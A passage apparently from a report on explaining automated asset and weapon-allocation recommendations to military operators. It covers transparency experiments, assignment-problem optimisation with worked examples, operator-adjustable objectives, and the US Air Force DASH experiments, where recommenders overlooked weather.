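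About one in five students never asked for the reasons (12 in the first experiment and 21 in the second). Planning systems commonly show details only after a click, but operators may not open an explanation even when there is no penalty for doing so. A warning that could change the decision should therefore be on the first screen. Keeping the calculations behind a click did no measurable harm in these experiments, though, because students who always saw them refused no more wrong plans than students who never did.

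The first experiment also varied the stakes by taking away more of a student's bonus for a wrong choice on a high-risk mission. Students chose the fuller screen only slightly more often on these missions (40 percent against 37), and their decisions were no more accurate. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of bonus and found that higher risk led people to check the advice more and reject wrong advice more often. The two results conflict, and the risk of losing part of a bonus of at most 30 Australian dollars is a weak substitute for the risk of losing an aircraft.

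### From students to trained crews

All of these participants were novices, mostly students, and each worked on one simple task for about two hours. Trained crews might do better with the same displays. In the second experiment on choosing a screen, students who began with high transparency did no better than those who began with low transparency. Among students who reached these screens in their last 50 missions, those with high transparency were faster, accepted more correct advice and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Using the extra information well seems to take practice, and a crew that uses a planner every day would get far more of it.

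Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point to studies of experts in other fields, including soldiers and nuclear plant operators, which have generally found that transparency improves performance. In one of these studies, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Experts in such studies often supervise or monitor a system rather than accept or refuse one recommendation at a time, so better performance in these studies doesn't show that experts would catch more bad advice about which asset to send.

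In other respects the experiments were easier than a planner's job. The weights were stated and correct, there were only two vehicles, and the recommender made only two kinds of mistake, both of which the students could detect by comparing numbers on one screen. Crews also have other work to do, and in the group's earlier experiments transparency didn't remove the harm done by a second task or by severe time pressure.

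Students also found out after every mission whether the recommender had been right, which over 200 missions gave them a good idea of how far to trust it. A planner in service who sends Aircraft B and gets usable pictures of the bridge will rarely learn whether Aircraft A would have been better, and so has much less chance to notice a mistake the system tends to make. Gegoff and colleagues suggest repeating their 2025 experiment without the feedback. Training could provide some of the feedback that planners lack in service, by giving crews old missions in which the recommendation was wrong and showing them afterwards which recommendations they had accepted.

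## Explaining an allocation across many tasks: planning by optimisation

In the Western Australian experiments, each mission was independent of the others, so the better vehicle for a mission was always the right one to send. When a system plans many tasks together, it may be right to send the best asset for one task to another task instead. That choice will look like a mistake to an operator who considers only the first task.

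### Sending the second-best aircraft

Suppose a second reconnaissance task arrives while the staff are still planning the one at the bridge. Only A and B are free, and each can take one task. Their scores for the bridge (task 1) were worked out earlier, and their scores for task 2 are invented.

| Aircraft | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.60 |

B scores higher than A on both tasks. If B goes to the bridge and A takes task 2, the scores total 0.98. If A goes to the bridge and B takes task 2, they total 1.27, so the system should send A to the bridge even though B scores higher there. Breaking down only the two bridge scores would give the operator accurate figures, but they would support sending B, which is the wrong decision. The reason to send A is that moving B to the bridge would gain 0.01 there and lose 0.30 on task 2, a net loss of 0.29.

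The total is highest when B goes to the task where its lead over A is larger. B leads by 0.01 on task 1, the bridge, and by 0.30 on task 2, so B goes to task 2. The two tasks count equally here, but if a point on task 2 were worth *v* times a point on task 1, the recommended allocation would total 0.67 + 0.60*v* and the reverse would total 0.68 + 0.30*v*. These are equal at *v* = 1/30, so B should go to the bridge only if the operator considers task 2 less than a thirtieth as important. The choice between the two allocations therefore isn't close, even though A and B are almost tied for the bridge on its own.

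### The assignment problem

Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score of asset *i* on task *j*, and let *v*ⱼ be the importance of task *j*. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan sends asset *i* to task *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The planner looks for the values of *x* that

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

while keeping to these rules:

- Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every asset *i* (no asset takes more than one task)
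- Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every task *j* (every task gets one asset)
- *x*ᵢⱼ = 0 wherever asset *i* fails a hard constraint of task *j*.

If tasks outnumber assets, the second rule has to become "at most one", and some tasks get nothing.

With two aircraft and two tasks there are only two complete allocations, but with ten of each there are 3,628,800. Exact methods can find the best one without checking them all, and a computer can solve this basic version quickly even for hundreds of assets. Military allocations are usually harder because a strike may need several aircraft and a tanker, one aircraft may visit several targets in turn, and some tasks may have to wait for others. Large problems of this kind, like SAM's, have no known efficient exact method, so planners often accept a good allocation that may not be the best.

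The sum in the objective makes the allocation hard to explain. The planner chooses all the assignments together, so the reason for sending A to the bridge may lie in a task that the operator isn't looking at and may not be responsible for.

### Solving again with the operator's choice

The question "why not B at the bridge?" has a general answer, which adapts the replanning method already described for whole plans:

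1. The operator names the assignment they expected.
2. The software adds it as a constraint (here *x* = 1 for B and task 1) and keeps all the others.
3. It solves the problem again.
4. If no allocation is possible, it reports the constraints that conflict.
5. Otherwise, it reports the change in the total and every task whose asset has changed.

With two aircraft, this gives the loss of 0.29 already found. Now suppose that a third aircraft, C, is free after all and that there is a third task. C scores 0.60 on task 1, 0.50 on task 2 and 0.55 on task 3. On task 3, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.45. The best allocation puts A on task 1, B on task 2 and C on task 3, for a total of 1.82. Requiring B on task 1 changes all three assignments, so the software has to solve the whole problem again.

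| Task | Recommended | With B on task 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.67) | B (0.68) | +0.01 |
| 2 | B (0.60) | C (0.50) | −0.10 |
| 3 | C (0.55) | A (0.40) | −0.15 |
| Total | 1.82 | 1.58 | −0.24 |

Swapping only A and B would leave C on task 3 and lose 0.29. Reporting that figure would exaggerate the case against the operator's idea, because there is a better plan with B at the bridge. A fair comparison uses the best allocation that includes the operator's choice.

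Operators who question an assignment will not always name a replacement. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 asked "why". They could turn 151 of the questions into constraints. The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why the plan used an action at all. Only 35 asked why it used one action instead of another, 17 asked why it left an action out, and 24 were about timing or order. If military planners ask similar questions, an interface that only lets them propose a different asset will leave most of their questions unanswered. Answering "Why are we sending B to task 2?" requires a constraint that forbids that assignment, not one that imposes a different one.

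The method assumes that the operator and the planner agree on most of the facts. Krarup and colleagues limit it to cases where both have the same list of actions and objects, the same goal and essentially the same starting situation, but differ over constraints, preferences or how to measure a plan. They cite Smith's argument that questions about mission plans often come from differences in preferences, and the method would suit such questions well. But if the records are wrong, solving again with them will repeat the error. In the F-35 example, every new plan would still assume that the pilots were qualified.

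#### When no allocation is possible

An operator who has asked for something reasonable should be told why there is no solution. The software can find the cause by removing constraints one at a time. If the problem still has no solution, the software leaves that constraint out. If a solution appears, the constraint is part of the conflict, and the software puts it back. The constraints left at the end conflict with each other, and removing any one of them would resolve that conflict.

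In the case with two aircraft, suppose the operator has already ruled out A for task 2 and now asks for B at the bridge. Nothing remains for task 2. The conflict consists of the operator's two requests, B's limit of one task and the rule that every task gets an aircraft. Dropping any of the four would make a plan possible. An operator who heard only that B was "unavailable for task 2" would not realise that their own earlier request was part of the problem. Large problems can contain several separate conflicts, so fixing one may reveal another. Researchers have used unsatisfied constraints to explain schedules for the Mars 2020 rover and for operating rooms, in work cited by Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024), in *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?*

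#### Ties and approximate answers

If the operator's allocation has the same total as the recommended one, the solver may have chosen between them because of something irrelevant, such as the order of aircraft in a list. Any explanation that gave fuel or arrival time as the reason would then be false. The display should report a tie and let the operator choose.

Ties can also cause a problem after the software adds the operator's constraint. Many allocations may share the best total, and the solver may return one that reshuffles aircraft on unrelated tasks. The operator would then have to read through dozens of changes that their request did not cause. A second objective prevents this by making the solver pick the tied allocation that differs least from the original.

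If the solver stops before proving that its answer is the best possible, the change in the total may partly reflect how well each search went. Suppose the recommended allocation scores 200, the solver has proved that no allocation can score above 204, and the operator's version scores 199. The operator's choice isn't necessarily worse, since a longer search might have found an allocation that includes it and scores 203. To show that the choice is no improvement, the software has to prove that no allocation containing it can score above 200. If the software can prove a ceiling of 199, the recommendation is better. If the lowest ceiling it can prove is 203, the comparison is unresolved.

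#### When the operator's plan is better

An exact solver can never get a higher total after someone adds a constraint, because every allocation that satisfies the new constraint was also available before. If the operator's version scores higher, the original search missed a better allocation, and the system should report this and offer the operator's plan.

More often, the operator's plan will be better for reasons outside the score. Suppose the operator in the three-task example knows that task 2 has been cancelled, although the software still lists it. The comparison shows that sending B to the bridge loses 0.10 on task 2 and 0.15 on task 3, because C moves to task 2 and A has to replace it on task 3. Without task 2, C can stay on task 3, and the total is 1.23 with B at the bridge, against 1.22 with A there, so the operator was right. The operator could not have seen this from a bare report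 of "0.24 worse", but might notice it from the list of affected tasks. Krarup and colleagues accept that the exchange may end with the user convinced that their own plan is better than any the planner can produce.

### Ranking whole allocations

An operator with no particular alternative in mind may still want to see the next best allocations. Large problems have too many allocations to list, but a method named after the operations researcher Katta Murty finds the next best ones in order. It takes the best allocation, divides all the others into groups that don't overlap, and finds the best in each group. In the three-task example, it works as follows.

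1. The best allocation is A, B and C on tasks 1, 2 and 3, with a total of 1.82.
2. One group contains every allocation that doesn't send A to task 1. The best of these sends C, B and A to tasks 1, 2 and 3, and totals 1.60.
3. The other group keeps A on task 1 but doesn't send B to task 2. It contains only A, C and B, which totals 1.62.
4. The second-best allocation overall is therefore the one that totals 1.62, and the third-best is the one that totals 1.60.
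5. To find the fourth, the method divides the group that contained the third-best allocation in the same way. The answer is B, C and A, with a total of 1.58.

Each step is an assignment problem with some pairs required and others forbidden, so the software that answers "why not B?" can also produce the ranking. The operator got the fourth-best allocation here by asking for B at the bridge, and would not have found it in a list of the top three. With hundreds of tasks, the next few allocations may be nearly identical to the best, so a ranked list is a poor substitute for letting the operator ask about specific assignments.

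The US Naval Postgraduate School used an extended form of Murty's method in a planning experiment in March 2009. Teams in a simplified maritime operations center had to plan tasks with scarce resources, using a decision aid that Han, Bui and colleagues (2013) describe in *Optimization-Based Decision Support Software for a Team-In-The-Loop Experiment*. The aid combined Murty's method with mixed integer programming, which solves problems where some decisions must be whole numbers, such as whether to send a ship. According to *Optimization-based decision support algorithms for a team-in-the-loop planning experiment*, a conference paper on the same exercise, the aid gave the cell that planned future operations the best few asset packages for each task.

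These packages were each for a single task. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it brings back the problem with A and B, because the top package for one task may include a ship that another task needs more. The aid could deal with this by showing, beside each package, the best total the whole plan could reach if the planners chose it. This would mean solving the optimisation problem once more for each package. The experiment can't show whether ranked packages improved anyone's choices, because it was designed to compare two ways of organising the center.

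### Changing the planner's objectives during a mission

Requiring a particular assignment doesn't change the planner's objective, so an operator who disagrees with the objective will have to correct one assignment after another. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested a more direct remedy by letting operators change the planner's objective during the mission.

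Each operator supervised two unmanned aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed unmanned aircraft. They searched an area for moving targets, tracked the targets they found and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed it. Operators identified targets and approved weapon launches, but they could not assign a task to a particular vehicle. The vehicles divided the tasks by auction. Each vehicle bid the amount by which a task would improve its own plan's score, and the highest bidder took the task.

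When the planner found a plan at least 5 percent better than the current one, a button flashed. The operator could then compare the two plans and drag an unassigned task into the new one to see whether the vehicles could fit it in. This "what if" test is similar to solving again, but it works on tasks instead of individual vehicles.

The planner could optimise for five objectives: covering the area, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Thirty people, only one of them with military experience, each used one of three versions of the screen. Ten had a fixed objective, ten could select one of the five objectives at a time, and ten could select any combination. Selected objectives had a weight of 1.0 and unselected ones had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected.

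Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement (orders on what to prioritise and what the operator may attack) stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other.

| Measure | Fixed objective | One at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission performance | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Targets found in the first 5 minutes of the changing mission | Fewer | Most | Fewer |
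| Correct reclassification of unknown targets | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| Changes to the objective per mission | – | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who destroyed a target when forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Own ratings of performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

Letting operators adjust the objective did not improve the overall results, but selecting a single objective helped when the rules also had a single priority. At the start of the changing mission, operators had to cover as much ground as possible, and the group that could select only one objective found the most targets. When operators selected only area coverage, that objective received about 87 percent of the total weight.

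The later rules were more complex, and from the tenth minute they ranked tracking first, saving fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. Operators who could choose only one objective had to ignore the other two or keep switching, which probably explains why they made more than twice as many changes as operators who could combine objectives. That second group had to weight the objectives equally, although the rules ranked them. Clare and colleagues suggest letting operators rank the objectives or rate each as high, medium or low.

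The three people who broke the rules were all in the group that could select only one objective. Clare and colleagues suggest that making so many changes increased the chance of error, though they can't rule out poor training or design as the cause. Three people out of ten is a small number, but the consequence was serious because each destroyed a target that the rules protected at the time.

Adjusting the objective did not noticeably add to operators' workload. They were busy for about the same share of the mission with all three screens, and rated their workload about the same. At one point in the changing mission, both groups that could adjust the objective answered a message faster than the group that could not. At another point, only the group that could combine objectives answered faster. Clare and colleagues interpret the faster answers as a sign of spare mental capacity.

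#### What the operators understood

Clare and colleagues conclude that adjustable objectives improved situational awareness. They measured this by how accurately operators answered questions about the mission and reclassified unknown targets after receiving intelligence. The evidence is better for reclassification, because the difference in question accuracy between operators with a fixed objective and those who could combine objectives narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

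Both measures concern the mission, not whether operators knew why the planner had made a particular assignment, and the operators' comments suggest that many did not. One operator, who could select one objective at a time, could not understand why tasks went unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. Another, who could combine objectives, wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." These operators could see that the plan responded when they changed the weights, but not why a particular vehicle hadn't been given a task. A list of the constraints that prevented an idle vehicle from taking the task would have explained this.

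Some operators who made such complaints may have been right that a better plan existed. Clare and colleagues treat the complaints as a problem of perception, since the algorithm had optimised the plans, but the guarantee they cite for the auction is that it reaches an assignment without conflicts, not that it reaches the highest possible total. Solving the same problem with an exact method, even after the mission, could have shown which complaints were justified.

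The experiment didn't record whether operators accepted good plans and refused bad ones, and it isn't clear what would have counted as a bad plan. An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues describe, shows why this is hard to define. Six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft and gave their highest ratings to the screen that let them control the objective most. But the best plans, judged on mission time and the value of the targets, came from a screen that didn't let them change the objective. The participants explained afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors, which is partly why they did worse on the researchers' measure.

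#### Ignoring the planner's prompts

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an earlier experiment with the same simulation, which examined operators who did not follow the planner's timing. Operators were prompted to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds but could also replan whenever they liked. Frequent replanning raised their workload and worsened the performance of the whole system, including for operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule.

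The prompts were only requests to look at a plan, which operators could then reject or change, so this result does not mean that operators should agree with the planner's plans. The link between ignoring prompts and poor results is also a correlation. Poor performers tended to have negative attitudes to unmanned aircraft, and people who played video games tended to cooperate more with the planner, so the operators who followed the prompts may have been better suited to the task anyway. About 35 percent of participants reported frustration with the planner. Explaining why a new plan was better might have persuaded some of them to look at it, but the experiment did not test that.

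In a follow-up, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let 29 operators set the interval between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds. Operators tended to stay near the starting value. When the interval began at 30 seconds, the median operator's average over the mission was also 30 seconds, and when it began at 120 seconds, the median was about 93. The shorter starting intervals led to worse performance. Adjustable weights may have the same weakness. If a planner starts with half the weight on time, many operators will probably leave it there, so even an adjustable setting needs a carefully chosen default.

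### Explaining an allocation to the people who do the work

An allocation with the highest total may still be unfair to the people who carry it out. If one squadron is slightly better than the others at every dangerous task, the total may be highest when that squadron flies them all. Zahedi and colleagues designed an allocator for teams whose members care about their own workload. It looks for an allocation that every member would accept after bargaining, then uses the imagined bargaining to explain the allocation.

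Each task would place some burden on each person, such as the time it would take them. In the simulated negotiation, the software and the team members take turns to propose an allocation. If anyone rejects a proposal, the next in line proposes the allocation that burdens them least among those not yet proposed. Delay increases the burden of any later agreement. The software works backwards from the end of the negotiation to find an allocation that nobody would do better by rejecting.

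In an example from Zahedi and colleagues, two people share five tasks. The software gives one of them tasks 2 and 5, and she objects that task 5 alone would be a fair share. The explanation describes what would follow from her objection. The others would not accept her proposal, so the software would offer her tasks 4 and 5. Her colleague would reject that and propose that she take tasks 2, 4 and 5, which everyone would accept. She would end up with more work than in the original allocation.

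Forcing an assignment, as in the earlier procedure, shows how much worse the operator's choice would make the whole plan, while the negotiation shows why the person who made the suggestion would end up no better off. The negotiation could help in a coalition, where partners have their own interests and may refuse a task. It would be of little use to an operator choosing between two aircraft, since aircraft have no interests of their own.

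Zahedi and colleagues tested the method with students, who imagined themselves in a team cooking a meal, doing a class project or writing a paper. In the cooking and class project scenarios, 38 participants saw the software's allocation beside alternatives that moved one task to another person. About 84 percent chose the software's allocation as fair in the cooking scenario, and about 86 percent did in the class project scenario. In the paper-writing scenario, 55 percent of the 40 participants chose the software's allocation as fair.

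In the cooking and class project scenarios, participants who objected rated three explanations. The first was only an assertion that the others would refuse the participant's alternative and that it might not give good results. The second was a list of everyone's costs for every allocation, and the third was the negotiation. An earlier version of the paper, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

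| Explanation | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Class project: understandable | Class project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion only | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The percentages imply that only about six people objected in the cooking scenario and five in the class project. With so few ratings, the safest conclusion is that giving reasons convinced people more than an assertion did. The negotiation was no more convincing than the full list of costs when there were three tasks. It was more convincing with five tasks, where the list was longer, but people also found it the hardest of the three explanations to understand, though the differences in understanding were not statistically significant.

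A more serious objection to this test, for a military planner, is that the researchers considered every allocation in it right, so a convincing explanation was always a good thing. Zahedi and colleagues also prove that their software can always find an explanation that defeats the person's alternative, provided it knows everyone's true costs. If its costs are wrong, it can still produce a negotiation that favours its own plan, and the person may find that just as convincing. The system's ability to answer every objection is therefore no evidence that its allocation is right.

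The researchers also simulated people who misjudged how hard tasks were for their colleagues. Those who underestimated the difficulty objected more and needed longer explanations, while those who overestimated it often had no objection. A unit that doesn't object may therefore simply be overestimating how busy the others are.

### When a trained policy makes the allocation

All these methods need a planner with an explicit objective, but a learned policy may make decisions without one. Such a policy can be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it runs through many simulated missions and is adjusted to earn more reward. After training, it can assign assets directly from a description of the situation, without comparing the totals of complete allocations. If it sends A to the bridge, the loss of 0.29 from sending B may not have affected the choice, because the policy may never have calculated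 it.

The operator can still ask what would happen with B at the bridge. The software can require that assignment, let the policy make the remaining ones, and simulate both this plan and the original. This may be enough for a decision, but it shows the consequences of the choice, not what determined it. The comparison can also be unfair, because requiring B at the bridge may create a situation that was rare in the policy's training. If the policy then assigns the other aircraft badly, the operator's idea will look worse than it is.

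Some learned policies estimate the value of each option before choosing one. If developers train them to estimate time, fuel and risk separately, the display can compare options A and B on each, much as it would with a weighted sum. These estimates would be closer to the actual reasons for the choice, but they are predictions learned from training missions and may be wrong where the real mission differs.

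A planner could also give the same tasks to an optimiser with a stated objective. If the optimiser finds a much better allocation, the operator has a good reason to refuse the policy's choice, even without knowing how the policy made it. However, developers often use learned policies because an optimiser is too slow. A planner might still have time to check a few important assignments this way, or to look for a pattern of mistakes in past missions.

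Some of the closest recent research is on games. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2025) proposes ways to explain the decisions of software agents in games where players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. It reports that people found the methods useful in two studies. One used a version of the board game Diplomacy without communication between players, and the other used a three-player game with communication, inspired by the prisoner's dilemma. Diplomacy resembles allocation in that players give orders to all their armies and fleets at once. But much of its difficulty is in predicting rivals, whereas an operator asking about the bridge needs to know how the choice sets back the other tasks. A more relevant test would be to train an allocation policy on missions without cloud, give it missions with cloud, and count how often each kind of explanation helped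 operators refuse an aircraft that couldn't see the target.

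## Matching weapons to targets in the US Air Force's DASH experiments

Solving an allocation again with the operator's choice can't reveal a factor missing from the planner's model, such as cloud cover. The US Air Force ran into this problem in 2025, when software teams built recommenders in two weeks and tested them with serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

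DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. The team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect Air Force and Space Force operations, leads the experiments, and the 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them in Las Vegas. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how they work. Battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools, which provides a baseline and shows the software teams what the job involves. The teams then write their tools, try them in similar scenarios and revise them as the battle managers give feedback. Each 2025 sprint dealt with one decision from a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions.

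### Three hundred options for each target

DASH 2, in July 2025, covered a decision the Air Force calls "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one team of military programmers took part. When a tasking arrived, their tools produced a ranked list of weapon systems for the crew to choose from.

Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that a single solution could, for example, combine weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link. The scenario also included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities.

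The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official results: the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working without them. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. The software's accuracy was "on par with human performance".

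Six thousand solutions for 20 problems is about 300 per problem, and 20 problems in an hour leaves three minutes for each. At ten seconds per solution, a crew would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. In practice it can look at only the first few, so the options it considers depend on the ranking. The later ones are still useful if the crew rejects the first few and needs another quickly, though the public accounts don't include how many of the 6,000 were near copies.

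Officials also gave different figures for the gain in speed. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team running the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team, said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software 120 times faster per set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option instead and gave a figure of 400 times. None of these figures clearly includes the time a crew needs to check the answer. If a crew spent two minutes checking, the whole process would take a little over two minutes instead of 16, making it about seven and a half times faster.

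### An infrared weapon under cloud

Claude was more cautious than the official account about the quality of the options, saying they "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target in cloudy weather. According to Breaking Defense, he described the errors as subtle.

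The two accounts can both be true. Software can be as accurate as people and still produce many bad options, especially if the people also made mistakes. The Department of War did not publish the crews' error rate for DASH 2. Even with equal error rates, software and crews can make different errors. A battle manager who picks a poor weapon under pressure has probably considered the weather, whereas software without weather data will repeat the same mistake every time it is cloudy.

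Officials gave two reasons for such omissions. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, then the squadron's commander, told DefenseScoop that some results were wrong because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables, which a person would consider automatically. Claude said two weeks was too short for developers to include all the right factors and checks. A tool needs both a weather report and a rule that infrared sensors don't work well through cloud. If either is missing, it will rank a weapon that relies on those sensors as if the sky were clear.

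The War Zone's headline calls the faults hallucinations, meaning false information that an AI model makes up. The word describes the cloud example poorly, because the software need not have made anything up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* is more careful, quoting a consultant who said that all AI models have problems with accuracy even if only generative ones hallucinate. An operator who checks a recommendation by looking for false statements in its explanation may find a hallucination but won't find an omission.

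Another official figure suggests that errors of this kind come in groups with a common cause. In one company's case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90, so one fault accounted for more than two-thirds of the invalid ones. This is an estimate of the change's effect, and the fault may have had nothing to do with weather. Errors with a common cause can fill the top of a ranked list. If the software ranks infrared weapons highly without accounting for cloud, the first four options may all be infrared weapons, and comparing them will not help.

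### Sound reasons for the wrong aircraft

The reconnaissance task at the bridge shows how convincing such a recommendation can look. Suppose that the developers had forgotten the rule that excluded Aircraft D because its sensor can't see through cloud, and that D had the following ratings (also invented).

| Candidate | Time (0.5) | Fuel (0.3) | Detectability (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
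| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.73 |

The system now recommends D, which can't take the picture. If the operator asks why it didn't choose B, the system can answer that D gains 0.10 on time and loses only 0.03 on fuel and 0.02 on detectability. These figures are correct and determined the result, so the explanation is faithful.

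Testing the weights makes the problem worse. If the ratio between the weights on fuel and detectability stays fixed, D ranks first for any weight on time between about 0.33 and 0.69. When the system correctly excluded D, B ranked first only between 0.32 and 0.52. An operator who judged the safety of a recommendation by the width of this range would be more confident in D, which is useless, than in B, the right aircraft.

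A battle manager would probably think of cloud and refuse D at once, but nothing in the explanation prompts them to consider it. The explanation directs attention to time, fuel and detectability, and an operator with three minutes may well check only those.

### Showing what the software did not check

A display could list the factors the software left out beside those it used. The DASH accounts describe no such display, so the argument for one rests on the cloud example and on laboratory results such as IMPACT's, where students rejected more wrong plans when the screen showed what the agent was uncertain about. The factors a display can list depend on the information available to the software.

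| What the software has | What the display can show | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| A current weather report and a rule about infrared sensors | "Excluded: infrared sensor, cloud over target" | Accept the exclusion or question the report |
| The rule but no report | "Works only in clear sky. No weather report" | Find out the weather |
| A report but no rule | "Weather not used in this ranking" | Judge which weapons the weather affects |
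| Neither | Nothing, unless someone else supplies a list of factors | Work through that list |

The last row is difficult because software can't report that it ignored a factor its developers never thought of, so the list has to come from the people who do the job. The baseline runs in each sprint, when crews work without the new tools, would be a good time to collect it. Someone could write down everything the crews ask about or look up, such as weather or the risk to civilians. Each tool would then have to mark every item as used, assumed or not checked. Items that nobody mentioned in the baseline would still be missing, but each company would no longer have to think of factors like weather on its own.

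The display should state an omission in words, such as "Weather not checked", because words are harder to overlook than a gap. The Western Australian charts showed omissions only as missing symbols, and they did not help students catch more errors.

Stating once, for the whole list, what the ranking ignores would also help crews handle the 300 options, which they have no time to inspect one by one. If a crew can see that the ranking ignores weather and knows the target is under cloud, it can remove every infrared weapon with one filter and then check only the top remaining options.

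Old data need similar treatment. A clear-sky report from six hours ago may be worse than none, because the software will count the weather as checked. Showing only a report's age did not help people in the RoboLeader experiments, so the display should compare the time the report expires with the time of the attack, for example "forecast valid until 14:00, weapon arrives 15:30".

Software often has to replace a missing fact with an assumption, which users can easily miss. If it treats unknown weather as clear, the ranking will be identical to one based on a report of clear sky. The display should therefore distinguish "clear" from "assumed clear".

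A plan may depend on dozens of assumptions, and a crew that sees the same long list beside every recommendation will soon stop reading it. The software could shorten the list by reversing each assumption in turn and ranking the options again. The first screen would show only the assumptions that change the top recommendation, and a click would show the rest. At ten seconds a run, testing a dozen assumptions would take two minutes, which is too slow for some targets but fine for many. The test works only if the software has a rule connecting the assumption to the options. Without the rule about infrared sensors, changing "clear" to "cloudy" would not change the ranking, and the software would wrongly leave the weather off the first screen.

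### 97 percent against 48

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved from choosing a weapon to generating complete courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting assets. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

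This compares the best machine with the typical human. Seven teams took part, and the best of seven scores will usually be higher than the typical one, even if the tools are equally good. Suppose each tool produces valid plans 85 percent of the time and evaluators test each on 30 plans (both figures are invented). The highest of the seven scores would then be about 93 percent on average, through luck alone. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. The accounts don't include the other tools' scores or the number of plans.

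Selection can't account for a 49-point gap, but the conditions also favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the performance data they knew.

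Both the people and the software started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its algorithm could use. Its 97 percent therefore reflects both the software and the work of the people who prepared the data. Staff would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

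Henley reports that the simulation did not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. A plan could count as valid without a full test of whether its weapons would work in that day's weather, so the 97 percent is also not evidence that developers had solved the weather problem.

Even so, an operator who rejected a machine's plan and made a new one themselves under these conditions would have taken about 19 minutes and had roughly an even chance of producing a valid plan. Telling the software what it had missed and asking for another plan would usually be better, if the software can accept the correction.

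### Longer chains in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three decisions in one experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how one tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the capabilities that could do it, and a third added the supporting assets. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Operators saw the same interface whichever tools were running.

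Chaining tools together makes an omission harder to trace. If the second tool ignores cloud and chooses an infrared weapon, the third may still find the right tanker and escort for it. An operator who asks about the tanker will get a good answer even though the plan can't work. Each tool would have to pass on a record of what it checked, assumed or left out, along with its output, all the way to the final screen. The research laboratory's software might be able to do this, since it already exchanges metadata (descriptions of the data) between tools, but Henley doesn't say that it carries such a record.

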